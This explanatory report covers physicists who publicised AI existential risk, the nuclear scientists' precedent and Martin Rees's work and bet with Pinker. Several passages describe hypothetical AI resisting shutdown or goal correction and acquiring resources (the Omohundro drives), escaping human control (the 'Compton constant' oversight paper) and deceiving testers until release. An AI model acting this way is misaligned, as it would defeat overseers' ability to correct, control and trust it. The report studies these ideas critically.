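# Physicists as founders and public voices of concern about existential risk from AI

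## Who the physicists were and what they warned about

A small group of physicists and astronomers helped build a public cause around the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The best known are Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees, who all made their names in cosmology or related fields. Between them, from 2003 onwards, they wrote books, founded institutes, organised conferences and open letters, and raised money for research.

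They worry mainly that engineers may one day build a machine that does most things better than people do, including designing machines. It would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, and these might well be the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. People normally fix a faulty machine by switching it off and correcting it. A machine that plans better than its makers could predict this and act to prevent it, since it couldn't reach its goal while switched off. The argument requires the machine to be extremely capable and the ordinary means of correction to fail, and critics dispute both. It doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

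### The basic terms

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is extreme on both counts, because it threatens everyone with either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential. A brutal world dictatorship would qualify if it lasted for ever, but not if it collapsed after ten years. Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machine descendants. The physicists' warnings are about people, so for them an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

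Bostrom also held that a danger counts as a risk if our best current estimate gives it some probability, even if it later proves to have been impossible. Anyone warning about a machine that nobody has built needs a standard like this because there is no record of accidents to consult, though such estimates are hard to check.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. For example, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of runaway machine intelligence, set the bar for human-level AI at the average person, which is far below the best specialist in every field. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Chalmers suggested that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The definition needs the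 phrase "nearly every domain" because, as the computer scientist Wilks (2019) pointed out, computers have long outperformed us at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Wilks also noted that Bostrom conceded his own definition was vague.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. Designers and humanity may want different things. A system that faithfully served a tyrant, for example, would be aligned with its designers but not with humanity.

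### The four physicists

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for his first 25 years in research, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, and now works mostly on the physics of intelligence, biological and artificial. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and he chairs it.

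Anthony Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has worked on theoretical cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and is now its president and chief executive. He also helped create the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to FLI's *Anthony Aguirre*, he and Tegmark founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics.

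Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation, and he was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge from 1979 to 2009. From 2014 until his death in March 2018, he publicly warned an enormous audience about existential risk from AI, though he founded neither of the institutes discussed in this report.

Martin Rees is an emeritus professor of cosmology and astrophysics at Cambridge and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal until he retired from it in 2025, when the UK government's *Astronomer Royal* (2025) named his successor. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

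### Where the argument came from

These four founded organisations and helped found a public cause, but they did not come up with the argument. It was about half a century old when FLI opened, and the people who had developed it were mostly statisticians, programmers and philosophers.

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will occur. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is now called the alignment problem.

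People quote the version in Good's 1965 article, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, the "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers tend to drop this condition. Chalmers's quotation, for example, stops just short of it. Good opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he suspected "survival"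 should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

Chalmers split the argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will soon lead to superintelligence. By "soon" he meant within decades, on the condition that no war, loss of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is the one Good's reasoning supports. But Good argued only that each machine can build a better one, not how much better it would be. If the first redesign gains ten points on some scale of ability, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and whether they do is a factual question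 about engineering that no definition of ultraintelligence can settle. Chalmers also acknowledged that the argument assumes intelligence is one thing that can be measured and compared between systems.

Good's timing was also wrong, since he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The missed date doesn't refute the mechanism he described, but it is a reason to judge that mechanism separately from the forecasts.

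For decades hardly any academics took this up. Chalmers described a debate that took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its own history, the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was originally meant to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that giving such an AI human values was a serious unsolved problem, and the institute changed course. The word "alignment" came more than a decade later. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and an invitation to speak there in 2009 spurred Chalmers to think further about the subject.

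Steve Omohundro explained why a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. The standard illustration is a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. There will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys the system or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More metal and energy mean more paperclips, so it also has a reason to acquire them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies, along with self-improvement, "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

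He claimed that this would hold for sufficiently advanced systems of any design, but the paperclip example doesn't support a claim that broad. The reasoning is rigorous for a machine that ranks its actions by their predicted effect on a fixed goal. Whether a particular AI system works that way, or will as it improves, has to be checked. Much of the later disagreement about AI risk is about this question.

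Omohundro is also hard to classify as either a physicist or an outsider to physics. He has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, as he recounts in *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, and then became a professor of computer science. So someone with a physicist's training was involved fairly early, but his paper uses utility functions and rational choice, which come from economics.

Bostrom brought these ideas together. In a 2002 paper, he had already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. He gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described how such a machine might arise, argued that the default outcome would probably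 be catastrophic, and discussed possible strategies for avoiding it. One of his main premises is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so greater intelligence alone won't make a machine kind.

Wilks objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods and successes, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum had built the conversation program ELIZA before he warned about it in 1976. If the objection is sound, it applies at least as strongly to Hawking and Rees.

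The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis, names Good, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, Chalmers and Bostrom as its defenders. He names none of the four physicists, which seems fair because they appear to have taken the idea from others.

### What the physicists added

The most obvious thing the physicists brought was fame. Good's article went largely unappreciated in his own profession. Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* spent 237 weeks on the *Sunday Times* best-seller list, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942* (2018), and when he said something about AI, newspapers around the world printed it. Fame doesn't make an argument stronger, but it gets the argument heard, which mattered a lot for one this neglected.

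They also helped found organisations, again alongside people from other fields. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who then met Rees, according to its *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021). Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a book on how civilisation might fail, almost a decade before. Tallinn then became one of the five founders of FLI, with the physicists Tegmark and Aguirre, and with Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

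The Future of Life Institute started a grant programme for AI safety research in 2015, which its *Our history* calls the first in the world to use peer review. A second round followed in 2018, and in 2021 the institute started a $25 million programme on existential risks in general. The physicists raised this money from donors and directed its use.

Their habits of thought are harder to identify, but physicists tend to ask what the laws of nature allow and then estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how far we are from the limit. Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, is a good test case. Speed doubles after two years, and the faster systems need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point speed is infinite. He later dropped the estimate. Chalmers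 gave the physical reply that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even just a finite supply of energy, rule out infinite speed.

But the same way of thinking gives the worry some support, because the physical limit on ability may be very high. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. On this one measure, the human brain is more than a million times slower than physics allows, so nothing in physics marks human ability as a natural stopping point. This estimate is useful but easy to overrate. It shows that greater ability than ours is possible, but not when anyone will build machines that have it or what goals those machines will have.

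### A short chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Rees publishes *Our Final Century* |
| 2012 | Rees, Price and Tallinn found CSER |
| 2014 | Tegmark, Aguirre and three others found FLI; Hawking begins his warnings about AI; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference and starts its grants; Metaculus opens |
| 2017 | FLI issues the Asilomar AI Principles; Tegmark publishes *Life 3.0* |
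| 2018 | Hawking dies |
| 2021 | FLI launches its $25 million grant programme |
| 2023 | FLI's open letter calls for a pause in training the largest AI systems; Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably safe systems |
| 2025 | An FLI statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence; Rees retires as Astronomer Royal |
| 2026 | Aguirre runs FLI as president and chief executive, with Tegmark as chair |

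By December 2026, the strongest AI systems could often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Researchers still had only imperfect methods for aligning and monitoring these systems.

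## The nuclear scientists' example and how far it fits AI

Physicists had campaigned against a danger to all humanity before. From 1945, some of the people who had built the atomic bomb tried to limit what governments did with it by petitioning officials, founding a magazine, signing a manifesto and meeting privately with colleagues from the other side of the Cold War. The physicists who warned about AI adopted several of these methods and inherited some of the earlier campaigners' authority. But the precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the first appeals failed and the treaty most often credited to scientists came eighteen years after Hiroshima.

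### From the Franck Report to the test ban

The campaign began in Chicago, at a laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. Physicists there had produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. By 1945 much of the work had moved to Los Alamos in New Mexico, and those who stayed had time to think about what would follow. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts that the report warned of a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Franck's committee wanted to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four physicists advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel included Robert Oppenheimer, the director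 of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory.

Leo Szilard, who had worked with Albert Einstein on a 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, drafted a petition in July 1945 asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed the petition, which went through official channels and almost certainly never reached Truman. Both documents were secret, so the scientists could appeal only to a handful of officials.

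Four months after Hiroshima, the Chicago group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, while an allied federation lobbied in Washington. Their one clear early success came in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission after scientists had campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a larger role. But they failed to get international control of the bomb, which mattered far more to them.

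The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover in 1947. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the page. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the editor moved it to three minutes, and it has since ranged from seventeen minutes in 1991 to less than two. The setting looks like a measurement but is a group's opinion. The Clock didn't move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, probably the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War.

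In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned that a war with such weapons might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

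The meeting took two years to arrange. According to the Indian magazine *The Caravan*, Jawaharlal Nehru offered to host it in Delhi, but the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian Uprising upset the plan. Russell then accepted an offer from the financier Cyrus Eaton to hold it in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, twenty-two scientists came in July 1957. They took part as individuals, so a Soviet and an American physicist could try out an idea without committing either government to it.

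The usual evidence that these conferences influenced policy is the "black box" proposal. As the British network Rethinking Security (2025) recounts, American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting proposed using sealed boxes of seismic instruments to detect secret nuclear tests. The boxes would have reduced the need for foreign inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as spies. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't cover underground tests, the kind the boxes were meant to detect. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without instruments on the other's soil.

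The boxes may still have helped by keeping the talks alive, and several participants moved between Pugwash and government. How much this mattered is hard to establish. In *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) lists the meetings' privacy and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Many of the confident claims also come from interested parties. For example, Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with "vital background work" on the treaty, but Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when they wrote.

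Scientists also had help from a frightened public. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) argued that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and he gave the 1963 treaty as an example. The Franck committee's failure is consistent with this, since it had good arguments but no engaged public to support them.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

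The Manhattan Project also gave AI campaigners a story about a calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the neighbouring air, and the fusion might spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see Compton about it. Horgan published a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding such a spread "incredibly unlikely".

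Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report of August 1946. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain per nucleus is roughly *n* × σ × *v* × *Q*, where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ is the target area that each presents for fusion, *v* is the speed at which they meet and *Q* is the energy that one fusion releases. Nobody had measured σ, so the three physicists assumed the worst, that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. They also assumed the most energetic plausible reaction and that all its energy stayed where it was released. The heated air loses energy because hot electrons radiate light as they swerve past nuclei, and that light escapes through the transparent air.

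Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 near 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the products of fusion would escape a much smaller ball before giving up their energy. This would take the complete fission of an estimated 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In so large a fireball, light would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton.

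The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex, that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and that further work was "highly desirable". The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes these reservations as evidence that the project went ahead with Trinity despite unresolved doubts. The dates weaken this reading, since Trinity took place in July 1945, thirteen months before the report. Physicists had done earlier calculations, and Bethe said that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was less sure, and wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then extrapolated further from known facts. However, he was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, and the contrast helped his case.

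The famous probability of a nuclear weapon igniting the planet comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe replied in the 1970s that there was never any such probability, because ignition "is simply impossible", and he thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of its quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

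Later retellings changed the number. Horgan's article gives one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure, and a Guardian article of May 2025, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, repeats Horgan's figure. A paper that Tegmark wrote with his students gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times larger than Buck's.

The physics is much better established than the anecdote. In 1975 the US government asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to check again whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and its director replied with new measurements and computer simulations. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, 25 times the size of Bravo, in air far more reactive than real air. The burning died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion.

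### The "Compton constant"

Tegmark wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three students at MIT, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligent system will escape human control. Tegmark and his students call the story about Compton "apocryphal" but argue that a good estimate would matter just as much for policy. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark said it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He argued that if several companies calculated the number by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for common safety rules. His own estimate was 90 per cent.

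The paper also shows how risk accumulates. If each attempt to control a superintelligent system fails with probability *p*, and one attempt occurs per period τ, the chance of still having control after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). With one attempt a year and *p* at 10 per cent, that chance drops below half in less than seven years. At 1 per cent, it takes about 69 years. Häggström makes the same point about accepting a 2 per cent risk of extinction each time a company releases a new model. After about 35 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

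This calculation assumes that every attempt carries the same risk, *p*, regardless of how earlier attempts went. If *p* mostly reflects our uncertainty about whether a method of control works at all, each success is evidence that it does, and the risk of later attempts falls.

Estimating *p* is the harder problem. The physicists of 1946 knew the forces between nuclei, could list the reactions that might matter and could replace each unknown quantity with a pessimistic limit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals. Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI system would succeed in supervising a stronger one in four simplified games. At one fixed gap in ability, the estimates ranged from about 9 to 52 per cent across the games. Those results can't support a figure of 90 per cent for the real world. The paper describes the work as only a first small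 step, and notes that expert estimates range from negligible to more likely than not. Häggström, who thinks the danger is real, says that no reliable estimates exist. He adds that testing won't supply them, because a system capable of deceiving its testers could behave well until its release.

Even the settled theory only set a limit on how the air could react. It didn't give the Manhattan Project a true probability, because it left out the nonzero chance that the physicists had made a mistake. The designers of the Bravo bomb, for instance, expected about six megatons and got fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert.

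Demanding that companies justify a Compton constant is therefore more useful than the number itself. The public learns something when a company can't explain why its number is low. But a company can also get a tiny number by picking convenient assumptions, and nobody could check it the way Livermore checked the nitrogen calculation.

### What the AI campaigners borrowed

Some of the borrowing is direct. FLI's open letters follow the example of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, with far more signatures, and its conferences bring together people from rival laboratories much as Pugwash brought together people from rival states. Rees took part in Pugwash meetings and knew Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who founded the conferences with Russell and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. When the *Bulletin* moved its Clock forward in January 2007, Rees and Hawking spoke at the announcement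 in London.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in 2017 it gathered support from 3,700 scientists from 100 countries for a United Nations treaty prohibiting them. States adopted the treaty that July, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. In October the institute gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998. During the Cuban Missile Crisis he had refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. Hardly anyone knew of this until 2002. The award honours people who prevented a disaster, and such people seldom become famous, because the disaster never happened.

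There was no need to copy the Doomsday Clock for AI, because the *Bulletin* itself now counts AI among its dangers. On 27 January 2026 it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) lists the use of AI without adequate controls among the reasons, alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biology. In the section on disruptive technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the board worried that people might use AI to design new pathogens, that commanders might rely too heavily on opaque systems in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that falsehoods made with AI would make every other threat harder to handle. It also criticised the US government for revoking an earlier order on AI safety.

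That section doesn't mention a superintelligent machine escaping human control. The atomic scientists' successors treat AI mainly as something that worsens existing dangers, whereas Tegmark and Aguirre treat it as a danger in its own right.

### Where the comparison fits badly

In 1945 one government owned the bomb, and by 1963 three governments could negotiate a test ban among themselves. The most capable AI systems, by contrast, come from competing private companies in several countries. Häggström complains that the head of such a company can decide to release a system without asking the people it might endanger. But private ownership also has an advantage, because governments can regulate, sue or inspect a company. Nobody outside the American government could have done any of that to the Manhattan Project.

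The bomb's effects were also visible. After Hiroshima nobody had to argue that it worked, and fallout from the Bravo test gave people who lived nowhere near a war a reason to object. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from thousands of kilometres away. Hardly anyone's livelihood depended on these tests, so countries gave up little by ending them. AI, by contrast, is a general technology that people use for ordinary work, and the disaster campaigners warn about hasn't happened. They have to persuade people to give up some of its benefits because of an argument about future versions.

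The comparison comes closest to working for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive plants can make and which inspectors can count. This is one reason nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people feared. Beard and Bronson note that Kennedy expected perhaps 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s, but that only ten have ever built the weapons. The most advanced AI chips are scarce too. Only a few companies make them, and training a leading system takes huge numbers of them in buildings that are hard to hide.

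But a trained AI system is a file, so a thief can copy all of it and leave the owner's version intact. A plutonium thief gets only a few kilograms, and the owner notices the loss. Running a copied AI system also takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Controls on chips could therefore slow the development of new systems, but they couldn't retrieve one that had already leaked.

### Insiders and outsiders

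The atomic scientists had built the weapons they warned about. They knew secrets that their critics didn't, and nobody could accuse them of misunderstanding the technology. The physicists who founded FLI hadn't built advanced AI when they began to warn about it, but had read other people's arguments and found them convincing.

Insiders can still disagree about policy, however. Franck, Oppenheimer and Teller all understood the bomb and agreed about what it could do, but Franck opposed using it without warning, Oppenheimer advised that a demonstration would not be enough, and Teller later campaigned for a more powerful bomb. The people who build AI disagree about what the technology could do as well as about policy.

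The atomic scientists' closest counterparts today work, or used to work, inside the AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI answered that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

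On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak said he had learned that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The same was true in 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance and his accusers cited both his left-wing sympathies and his reluctance to build the hydrogen bomb.

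The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of the methods behind today's AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). The obvious objection is that the companies would go on without their most careful people. Rotblat's case supports both the advice and the objection. He left Los Alamos late in 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb of its own, and his departure didn't delay the American one. But he then had about sixty years to work against nuclear weapons, and he spent much of that time running Pugwash.

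## Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre on existential risk

Martin Rees came to the subject from arms control. He had attended Pugwash meetings and lectured for years on weapons, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists, and in 2003 he turned his notes into a book, *Our Final Century*. In it he warned general readers that technology might wreck civilisation, eleven years before Hawking began warning about AI. But AI was only a small part of the book, and Rees still worries more about engineered viruses and failing power grids than about machines taking over.

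For most of that time he spoke as Astronomer Royal, a title he held from 1995 until July 2025, when the King approved the space physicist Michele Dougherty as his successor (UKRI, *STFC's Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*). The title gives its holder no authority on viruses or computers, and Rees jokes about this. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015), he recalled a tycoon in Davos who mistook him for the Queen's astrologer and lost interest in his predictions when he learned that Rees was an astronomer. Rees thought the tycoon was right to lose interest, because "scientists are rotten forecasters".

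### The argument of *Our Final Century*

Rees argued that technology was putting the power to cause mass death into ever more hands, and that sooner or later someone would use it, deliberately ("terror") or by accident ("error"). Building a nuclear weapon takes a large industrial plant and usually a government, but a small laboratory and a few trained people may one day be enough to build a dangerous virus.

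Biology has since moved in the direction he feared. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), an article he wrote with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, gives several examples. The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, and twenty years later sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. In 2011 two research groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could build smallpox too. Accidents also happen at well-run sites, as in 2007, when a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock.

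The risk grows with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, even if people become no more malicious or careless. Suppose that each person with this ability has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If a thousand people have it, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.1 per cent. If a million have it, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Rees expected thousands or even millions of people to have the ability by 2020. He also thought regulation would fail, because governments can't enforce even their drug laws worldwide.

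The weak point is the assumption that the risk per person stays the same as the number of people grows. Most of the newcomers might be supervised students and technicians, and better safeguards might spread along with the equipment.

### What the 50 per cent refers to

People remember the book for the figure 50/50, but they disagree about what it measures. Sources even differ on the subtitle. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003), a review by the former diplomat Crispin Tickell, lists it as *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, while Grayling's *Apocalypse Now* lists it as *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* The American publisher's description, in a library record for *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003), gives humanity "a mere 50/50 chance" of surviving the century. Rees's own title had ended in a question mark, which his British publisher deleted.

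The book is more careful. In the sentence Tickell quotes, Rees gave "our present civilisation on earth" a "no better than 50-50" chance of lasting until 2100, but humanity could survive the end of that civilisation. Asked in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no. He meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

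Those two versions don't quite match either, since a civilisation might suffer such a setback and recover. Neither is an estimate of existential risk, which requires extinction or a permanent loss. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk at about one in six over the next hundred years. Rees and Ord could both be right, because Rees's number also covers disasters from which humanity recovers.

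Rees did not calculate his 50-50 odds. He told Vision that they showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the century would end well, which makes the number closer to an admission of ignorance than to a forecast. Tickell had more faith in human ingenuity.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees did make one prediction precise enough to bet on. On Long Bets, a website where the winnings go to charity, he wagered that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties included both the dead and people who needed hospital treatment. Pinker, who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side in 2017 for $400. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

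Pinker argued that past biological attacks and accidents had killed nowhere near a million people. The Rajneeshee cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984 without killing anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed 66. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that a good record gives false comfort when rare, extreme events dominate the risk, much as an investor can lose years of gains in a day.

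Pinker's point about motive is a good argument against the risk of terrorism. It applies much less to laboratory accidents, because the people who might cause one are skilled by definition and mean no harm, and hundreds of laboratories study dangerous pathogens.

Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural epidemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees thought the evidence too weak and agreed to wait.

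According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, Rees and Pinker agreed on a test in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that they took the test from Metaculus, the forecasting platform that Aguirre helped create. The question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

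By then neither man thought the result matched what had probably happened. Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees said the odds now favoured a leak too. Later that January the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed old intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. An intelligence agency's assessment wouldn't have counted under the agreement anyway. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of pathogens reached a different view. Its members write in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

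The test had measured what health agencies would say publicly, and Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory, had predicted that they would say nothing. The result is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous biotechnology is. Rees told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan, because having someone to blame would worsen relations between America and China.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

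Rees founded the centre in 2012 with Huw Price, who had recently taken up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped write the software for Skype and then become alarmed about AI. Price later recalled Tallinn telling him, in a taxi they shared in Copenhagen, that he sometimes thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. The centre combined Tallinn's worries about AI with Rees's about biology and the environment. Rees also brought considerable standing in Cambridge, where he was Master of Trinity College until 2012.

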